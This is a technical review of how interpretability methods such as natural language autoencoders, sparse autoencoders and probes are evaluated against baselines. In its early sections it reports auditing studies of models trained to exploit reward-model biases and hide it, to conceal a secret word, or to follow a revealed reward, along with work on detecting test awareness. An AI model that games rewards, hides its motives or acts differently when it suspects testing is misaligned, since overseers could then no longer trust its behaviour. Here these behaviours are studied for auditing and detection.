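Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims in the descriptions, which they call confabulations, are usually related to the context. For example, a description might name a king from the right dynasty who doesn't appear in the text. Claims about themes are more often true than claims about details, and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more often true than isolated ones. The researchers therefore advise people to read the descriptions for themes rather than trust individual claims, to give more weight to repeated claims and to confirm any conclusion with another method.

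This is sensible advice, but it rests on claims about the input, the only ones that could be checked. A verbalizer that reliably described a text's themes could still be wrong about what the model believes or intends. The case for natural language autoencoders therefore depends on examples where they revealed something that wasn't in the text.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and before any obvious cue in the message. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. Descriptions that only repeated the input couldn't have provided this clue, and the training data confirmed it independently.

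A more controlled test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit the known biases of reward models (the models that score answers during training) and to hide that it was doing so. The model had learned about these biases from invented documents, including a fictitious Oxford study. AI agents had to find the root cause of this behavior. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could succeed without access to the training data, while SAEs gave no reliable help. When the agents could search only the pretraining documents, which included the invented ones, plain text search worked well and the autoencoder added nothing. When they could also search the data from later training, they mostly searched that data instead, and the autoencoder raised their success rate.

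The results of Li and colleagues raise a doubt about this success. The verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had also learned about the fictitious study and could have mentioned it from memory. An auditor might not care, since the misaligned model has the same memory, but the description would not be evidence of what the activation contained. However, autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models in general, although they should have had the same memory. The verbalizer's descriptions therefore seem to depend on the activation it receives.

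Subtracting one model's activations from another's is a more direct way to rule out copying. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and had an autoencoder describe the difference. If both models read the same text, most of what the activations encode about it cancels out. The descriptions still revealed the secret word for most of the models.

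The evidence is less favourable for ordinary behaviour, where nobody has planted a secret. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) measured the gain in simulatability from activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and SAEs. An AI agent saw a conversation and had to predict whether a given edit to it would change the model's behaviour. The agent could also query one of the tools up to five times. In one case, the model misdescribed the range of a function called randomNum(max, min), and renaming the parameters a and b nearly eliminated the error.

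None of the tools improved on the agent's predictions from the conversation alone. The result held for two target models and for agents from three companies, and an overnight search for better prompts didn't change it. The agents used the tools, but misleading outputs offset the helpful ones. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. Three of the four authors also worked on the original autoencoders, so hostility to the method can't explain the result. The result is also consistent with the successful audits, since a description can help when the cause isn't clear from the text but adds little when a capable reader can work it out.

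### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue on philosophical grounds that a successful round trip shows that the description contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that it is right about what the activation does. A library's shelf mark picks out one book without describing its contents, and even a false sentence can identify an activation in this way if the reconstructor can map it to the right one. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) reports that, in practice, better reconstruction of activations didn't necessarily lead to better reconstruction of behaviour.

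The usual way to test what an activation does is to change it, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this by editing the descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference:

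$$\Delta = \hat{h}(z_{\text{edited}}) - \hat{h}(z_{\text{original}}).$$

Adding a scaled copy of $\Delta$ to the model's activation at the end of the first line made the model end the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect in Opus 4.6, but it worked in Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had found the planning.

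This shows that the reconstructor can turn words into a direction that affects the model. It is weaker evidence that the original description was true, because a direction associated with mice might promote the word "mouse" whatever the model had planned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this, and their second experiment partly addresses it. The model had to give an odd number, but its instructions revealed a reward for even numbers, and it usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description, which didn't name the desired answer, made odd answers much more common. A random direction of the same kind had less effect.

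Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice, but argue that this doesn't make it a belief about rewards. The added direction may work like a new instruction that penalizes even numbers. They make a similar objection to using autoencoders to detect whether a model suspects it is being tested. The descriptions mention tests more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often when researchers make the evaluations more realistic. The same differences would appear if the activations encoded only how artificial the prompt looks.

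Their objection applies to most interpretability methods, since no single intervention can show whether a state is a belief. It applies more strongly to autoencoders because their output is worded in terms of beliefs and intentions, and the verbalizer would use those terms whether or not they fit.

### Rewarding accuracy

If the score ignores accuracy, one can try adding accuracy to the reward. Dingeto rewarded the verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depends on. The reward went up, but a separate audit found no improvement. The verbalizer had merged and repackaged its sentences, which changed the units the reward counted. An independent developer had more success on Qwen 3.6-27B with a simpler reward, the share of names and numbers in the description that also occur in the input. That share rose from 12% to 42%, while explained variance stayed at about 0.42. But the easiest way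 to earn this reward is to copy names and numbers from the input.

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) explicitly aim to recover the input, so even a perfect version of their method would return only the input. One model reconstructs the source text from an activation, and a separate model answers questions from that reconstruction alone. They reward reconstructions that support correct answers and preserve names and numbers. On Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on questions about the gist was 0.59, compared with 0.45 for the best earlier method, and accuracy on details rose from 0.53 to 0.62. The intermediate text makes errors easier to trace. But the same model supplied the rewards and judged the final answers, and the share of highly repetitive outputs grew from under 1% to 28%, so some of the gain may come from text that suits that model.

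Lek and colleagues change how the reconstruction is scored instead, because squared error can ignore true information as well as tolerate false claims. Suppose the activation is equally likely to be any of four vectors: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The description "horizontal" rules out two of them. But the two that remain average to (0, 0), so any guess of length 1 still has an expected squared error of 2, the same as with no description. In general, if $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations that fit description $z$, the lowest expected error is

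$$2 - 2\,\lVert \mu(z) \rVert,$$

and a true statement that leaves this average unchanged earns nothing.

In their version, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and uses the description to remove the noise. "Horizontal" now helps, because it rules out vertical vectors that might otherwise fit the noisy copy. The share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 84% to 72% for Qwen, from 78% to 61% for Gemma and from 81% to 73% for Apertus, while the descriptions remained about as informative. Most claims were still unsupported or contradicted. Quoting the input would presumably help to remove noise too. Lek and colleagues considered checking claims against the source text during training, but expected this to bias the descriptions away from what can be learned from the activation alone.

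Dingeto's solution is to train the target model so that chosen facts stay easy to read from its activations. An independent probe can then check the verbalizer's claims about those facts. On a small Pythia model, the probe separated true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the extra training. The method requires choosing the facts in advance and altering the target model, so it can't help with an unexpected discovery such as the faulty Russian training data.

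## Which baselines an interpretability claim should have to beat

Trivial strategies score well on these metrics in five ways. Some give a constant answer, such as the most common label. Some copy, as when an explanation repeats the whole input or a patch carries over the finished answer. Some rely on surface cues, such as the wording of the prompts in a dataset of lies. Some benefit from input structure that survives random weights, which is how an SAE can find latents with simple labels in an untrained network. And some succeed because the fitted part is too flexible, as when an alignment map can match a random network to an algorithm. Deletion tests fit these categories least well, because a large deletion damages the output regardless of how the deleted parts were chosen.

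The table gives a baseline for each strategy, in the same order. The last column names researchers who have used the baseline. "New" marks a proposal made here, and "adapted" marks a published experiment that could serve as a routine baseline.

| Metric | Trivial strategy | Baseline | How to run it | Claim that fails if the baseline does as well | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | Always give the most common label | The most common label | Count the labels in the test set | The activations reveal the property | Standard practice |
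| Causal editing with an SAE | Change nothing | No edit | Score the network's unedited answers | The latents control the fact | New |
| Counterfactual Test | Repeat the input | A copy of the input | Score the copy as if it were the explanation | The explanation picks out the influential words | Siegel and colleagues |
| Patching recovery | Copy the finished answer | The same patch in randomized networks | Patch the same layer and position | The recovery shows where the trained network does the work | New |
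| Verbalizer's accuracy on questions | Answer from the text | The same language model without activations | Give it the text and the question | The answers reveal what the target knows | Li and colleagues |
| Verbalizer's explained variance | Quote the end of the text | A quotation as long as the description | Train a second reconstructor on quotations | The description adds something to the input | Adapted |
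| AUROC of a lie probe | Read the wording | The strongest text classifier available | Train it on the same texts and labels | The probe detects something the text doesn't reveal | Garg; Braun |
| F-AUROC of explanations | Guess which words matter | Explanations by another model | Give it only the text and the answer | The model reports its own reasons | New |
| Deletion score | Hide a whole region | The heatmap of a different image | Swap heatmaps between images | The heatmap shows what mattered in this image | New |
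| Probe accuracy | Identify the word and give its usual label | A lookup table and a randomized network | Build the table from the training labels, and retrain the probe on the random network | Training made the property easier to read | Zhang and Bowman |
| SAE label score | Fire on one token | A text search for that token, and an SAE trained on a randomized network | Score both with the same labelling model | The latent represents a learned concept | Search: new. Network: Heap and colleagues |
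| Probe accuracy | Memorize each word's label | Random labels for words | Retrain the same probe on the random labels | The probe found more than word identity | Hewitt and Liang |
| SAE probing and reconstruction | Fit the other parts around random ones | An SAE with frozen random parts | Train it on the same activations | The score depends on what the frozen part would have learned | Korznikov and colleagues |
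| Circuit faithfulness | Keep enough of the model | The circuit with 5% of its connections exchanged | Make random exchanges and keep the size constant | These particular connections carry out the task | Adapted |
| Interchange intervention accuracy | Let the map do the computing | The same search on a randomized network, and a search for an algorithm the network can't be using | Keep the type of map and the amount of training the same | The network follows the algorithm | Sutter and colleagues |

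In the patching baseline, a random network may give almost the same output for two prompts, so it is better to fit one recovery figure to all the prompts by least squares than to divide by a tiny difference on each. Swapping heatmaps between images is easy, and it controls for both the shape of the deleted area and photographers' tendency to put the subject in the middle.

### Gain over baseline

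A method can beat its baseline by very little. It therefore helps to express the margin as a share of the improvement that was still possible:

$$\text{gain over baseline} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{baseline}}$$

The ceiling is the best achievable score, usually 1. A gain of 0 means a tie with the baseline, a gain of 1 means the score reached the ceiling, and a negative gain means the baseline did better. The formulas for patching recovery and loss recovered have the same form, and Garg's preferred measure for text classifiers is this formula with a ceiling of 1. The next table applies the formula to published scores, rounded to two decimals, with a ceiling of 1.

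| Score | Method | Baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE labels (soft-frozen decoder as baseline) | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| SAE probing with one latent (frozen decoder) | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| SAE probing with five latents (frozen decoder) | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| SAE causal editing (soft-frozen decoder) | 0.72 | 0.73 | −0.04 |
| SAE causal editing (frozen decoder) | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Ministral verbalizer, latent interpretation tuning (text only) | 0.61 | 0.68 | −0.22 |

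The trained SAE's label score of 0.90 closed less than a quarter of the gap between its baseline and a perfect score. The two causal-editing rows show how much the result depends on the choice of baseline. The soft-frozen decoder can still learn a good deal, so a tie with it is less damaging than a tie with a decoder that can't learn at all.

The gain of 0.10 could easily be zero. Both probing scores are averages over three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.026 and 0.014. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference is −0.03 to 0.08, or a gain of about −0.1 to 0.3. The label scores come from a single run, so the same interval can't be calculated for them. Korznikov and colleagues also give the soft-frozen score as 0.87 in one place and 0.88 in another, and using 0.88 lowers the gain from 0.23 to 0.17. Small differences like these change the gain more when the baseline is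 closer to the ceiling.

An average can also hide where a gain or loss comes from. About three quarters of the Ministral verbalizer's shortfall came from one of the six question sets, which asked which constellation a star belongs to. The verbalizer scored 0.39 on that set, and the text-only model scored 0.67. Without that set, the gain would be about −0.06.

The ceiling is often a guess. Suppose the best short label for a typical latent would score only 0.93, because no short phrase covers every case in which the latent fires. The gain for SAE labels would then be 0.03/0.06, or 0.50 instead of 0.23.

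The verbalizer's ceiling may be no higher than its baseline. Because the verbalizer started as a copy of the target, even a perfect report of what the target knows would score about the same as the text-only model. The denominator is then close to zero, and no score on these questions could demonstrate access to the target's knowledge. Using a different model as the verbalizer might solve this, but Li and colleagues found that this approach barely works so far. Llama named the right currency from its own activations 79% of the time, while Ministral never named it from Llama's activations.

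### Testing against randomized networks

A gain measures the size of an advantage, but it doesn't show whether chance could have produced it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a statistical test for this. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many places in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, and found some that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. At the usual 5% threshold, testing 10,000 places that contain only noise produces about 500 false positives.

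The paper repeats the mistake on a BERT model with random weights. Many of the correlations between the model's activations and the sentiment of 300 film reviews came out as "significant". Correcting for multiple tests would remove such flukes, but it doesn't help when a probe succeeds because the random network carries real information about its input.

For that case, the paper makes random networks the standard of comparison:

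1. Apply the interpretability method to the trained network and record its score, $T_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Randomize the network $B$ times, and apply the whole method again each time.
3. Count how many of the random networks score at least as high as the trained one.

The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

The added 1 counts the trained network itself. If the trained network were no different from the random ones, it would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all $B + 1$ networks. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even 20 can be enough for a significant result at the 0.05 level. With 100, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01.

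The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, using 100 random networks for each. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did far better than guessing on every layer of the trained BERT, but they did not significantly beat the random networks on any layer. Their advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, so the test may have missed a real difference because it used only 1,000 reviews. For part-of-speech tags, only probes on the middle layers passed the test.

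The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations that their names produce in Pythia-160M. In the random networks, only the layers above the trained token vectors were random. Probes on the token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and probes after all the random layers still explained about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network their lead was about 25 standard deviations. That rules out chance, but the random networks differ so little from one another that even a small lead amounts to many standard deviations. Papers should therefore report the size of the gain along with the p-value.

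A fully random network is also easy to beat, and the paper calls its own test a low bar. It lists several milder alternatives, each of which suits a different claim:

- **Randomizing everything above the token vectors** shows what the trained layers add to the words.
- **Reinitializing one block** of layers shows whether the result depends on that block.
- **Rotating the activations at random** tests claims about single neurons. It leaves a linear probe almost unaffected, since the probe can learn to undo the rotation.
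- **Using an earlier checkpoint** from training shows whether the result was there before the network could do the task.
- **Shuffling the labels** shows how much the method can fit without any real relationship.

Most of these baselines don't require retraining the network, and some need only a single pass through it. But reinitializing one block has the same weakness as deleting pixels, because the later blocks receive activations unlike any that occurred in training.

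### Several explanations that fit equally well

Beating every baseline doesn't make an explanation the only good one. Statisticians call a problem non-identifiable if the evidence can't single out one answer, however much of it they collect. The *Dead Salmons* paper gives a minimal example. A network receives an input $X$ that is either 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, $A$ and $B$, each copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1:

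$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \text{ or } B.$$

Suppose a researcher tests circuits by setting every node outside the circuit to 0. A circuit containing only $A$, only $B$, or both always gives the network's output. An empty circuit is wrong whenever $X$ is 1, so all three circuits have a gain of 1 over it. Preferring smaller circuits eliminates the one with both nodes but leaves the other two tied. No rule that treats $A$ and $B$ alike can break the tie, so the accurate report is that either node is enough.

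In this example, more interventions can identify the right circuit. Setting $A$ to 1 when the input is 0 makes the network output 1, but the circuit with only $B$ still predicts 0. Setting $B$ to 1 rules out the other small circuit in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both nodes. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. Sutter and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible alignment map can fit the interventions too.

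Non-identifiability is not the common root of the field's false discoveries, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concludes it is. With ordinary regularization, a random BERT has exactly one best linear probe, so the probe is identifiable, but its accuracy is still misleading. The paper itself attributes this example to uncorrected multiple tests and to a mismatch between what the probe measures and what people claim. Baselines can help with this kind of mismatch, but not with the two-node network.

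Readers of published work often can't tell whether another explanation would have fitted as well. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 3,575 papers that used interpretability methods in genomics, using a language model to extract the details. Of these papers, 86% used only one method, and nearly half judged the result by eye. They then compared five attribution methods on three models that predict where certain proteins bind to DNA. The average rank correlation between two methods' scores was at most 0.373, and for one pair it was −0.021. The two methods that agreed most on the 20 most important positions had an intersection over union of 0.494, so they shared about 13 of the 20.

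Such disagreement doesn't always mean that one of the methods is wrong about the model, because attribution methods define importance differently. Picard and colleagues showed that two of them can each be right under a different way of deleting a pixel. Knowing where a protein binds doesn't settle which method is right either. For two of the five proteins, the highlighted positions almost never overlapped the known binding site. Zhou and colleagues had chosen those two because their targets lie in stretches of DNA with an unusual mix of letters. A model may have used that mix instead of the site, in which case a highlight outside the site could be correct about the model. Running a second method can still show, with little extra work, that a finding depends on the first.

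### Shortcuts that a baseline can't see

A claim can beat its baselines and still rest on a shortcut that none of them can detect. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrated this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* with altered versions of SNLI, a dataset of premise-hypothesis pairs. In one version, they included each hypothesis three times, once with each label, and replaced every premise with the name of the correct label. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis therefore can't do better than chance, but a model that also sees the premise can score 100% by reading the label there.

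A premise-only classifier would expose that trick, so in the second version they split the label between the sentences. They added a code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis:

| Premise | Hypothesis with B | Hypothesis with D | Hypothesis with F |
|---|---|---|---|
| With A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| With C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| With E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

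Every code word goes with all three labels, so neither sentence reveals the answer alone. The two code words together always do.

Ordinary SNLI contains milder shortcuts of this sort. A BERT classifier given only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%, correcting about 15% of the earlier errors. For the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", the extra noun was "camera", and the classifier correctly switched from entailment to contradiction. Children in the training captions tend to smile at cameras. A classifier given only one of the sentences will miss this pattern, whether it is considered an artifact or common sense.

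A lie probe could beat every text classifier and still rely on a shortcut, such as the probability that the model assigns to an answer. Feng and colleagues compare a partial-input baseline to a hypothesis test. The baseline can confirm or reject one suspected shortcut, but nobody can list all the shortcuts in advance. When a claim beats a baseline, the researcher should therefore report which shortcuts that baseline would have detected.

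A baseline's ability to use a cue doesn't show that the method uses it too. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which is about language models that judge where an AI agent went wrong, tests whether a judge uses a cue by moving that cue within the record of the agent's work. The error stays where it was, so any change in the judge's answer must come from the cue. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) traces a similar approach in natural language inference to Srikanth and Rudinger, who used edited examples to study whether models rely on the hypothesis alone. One could test a lie probe the same way, by rewording the prompt without changing whether the answer is a lie and checking whether the probe's output changes.

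### When a random network does as well

A tie with a random network doesn't make a finding false. In the part-of-speech experiment, most layers of BERT failed to beat the random networks, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns against concluding that those layers lack information about grammar, since much of that information is already in the token vectors. The claim that training put the information there or made it easier to read does fail.

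For some purposes, a tie with a baseline doesn't matter. A company that stores activations may want to know whether someone could recover a customer's age from them. If a probe can, the company has a privacy problem, even if a probe on a random network would do just as well. But the same result wouldn't be evidence that the model forms an opinion of its users. The table of baselines therefore lists a claim for each baseline, and a tie counts only against that claim.

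### Baselines as targets

People who have to beat a baseline may find ways to do so that don't improve their method. SWAG, a multiple-choice test, uses wrong answers selected so that a group of partial-input and other simple classifiers couldn't identify them. BERT, which saw the full input, then solved the dataset easily. Feng and colleagues conclude that this procedure may produce datasets just hard enough that the baselines fail.

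The same could happen with interpretability metrics. Someone who builds a dataset of lies could keep removing examples until word counts no longer predict the label, which would leave subtler cues in place. It is easier to weaken a baseline by putting less effort into it than into the method, and this can happen without bad intent. If a better-tuned baseline would score 0.87 but the published one scores 0.80, a method that scores 0.90 has a gain of 0.50 instead of 0.23. The false alarms in Braun's simulations had a similar cause.

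Korznikov and colleagues publish a short protocol that guards against some of this. Researchers train the baselines alongside the new SAE with identical data and settings, score them on every metric used to support the claim, repeat the runs, and interpret each gap separately instead of giving a single pass or fail. Identical settings can still favour the SAE if its designers chose them for it. Under a stricter rule, someone else would build a baseline after the method is final, and the researchers would publish the raw scores so that others could calculate the gain over a stronger baseline.

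### Usefulness as the test

Some researchers prefer to test whether a method helps with a practical task. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was moving away from trying to reverse-engineer networks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes the new approach as working on measurable tasks that stand in for real safety problems, such as finding a hidden goal that someone has deliberately given a model. The team tries simple methods such as prompting first, and develops more complex ones only if those fail. The checklist in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) includes a similar requirement to outperform standard methods such as prompting and fine-tuning.

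There is a strong case for requiring interpretability tools to beat prompting on a practical task. Prompting is a much harder baseline to beat than a random network, and a tool has to provide something its users couldn't easily get without it. None of the three tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested helped AI agents more than reading the conversation did, and high label scores or explained variance would not have revealed this. Testing on a practical task also makes it unnecessary to agree on a definition of faithfulness.

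*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post, argues against requiring interpretability methods to beat black-box methods at improving some chosen result. It predicts that improving the result will replace understanding the model as the measure of success. Working with activations takes extra effort, and methods that do so will have to compete with black-box methods that avoid it. The research that survives will then be whatever improved the result, whether or not anyone learned how the model works.

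Leo Gao, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), gives two reasons to want understanding for its own sake. The first is that different hypotheses about a model, such as whether it is scheming, may predict the same behaviour, and only knowledge of its workings could tell them apart. The second is that a safety method people understand is more likely to keep working on future models, or at least to give some warning before it fails. Gao agrees that progress must be measurable and believes that existing metrics can measure it. One such metric replaces activations with values simulated from a written explanation and checks whether the model still performs as well. But Gao also writes that every current technique scores exactly zero on the strictest metrics, so researchers have to use weaker ones, on which trivial strategies tend to do well. One person who replied to the post doubts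 that full understanding is possible, since no one could hold all the detail that a model has absorbed. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that each side is right about something important.

The right baseline depends on the claim. If the claim is that a tool helps people audit models, the baseline should be the same people working without the tool, not a random network. This comparison still needs an estimate of uncertainty, because *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that usefulness benchmarks can also produce false discoveries.

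Success on an auditing task isn't enough to show that a tool helps by revealing the model's internal state. A verbalizer might help an auditor by suggesting ideas from its own memory, or just by prompting a second look. Drug trials use placebos to deal with a similar problem. An interpretability placebo could be the same tool applied to activations from an unrelated conversation, with the auditors unaware of which version they have. If they do equally well with both, the tool may still be worth using, but their success isn't evidence that it reads the model's state.
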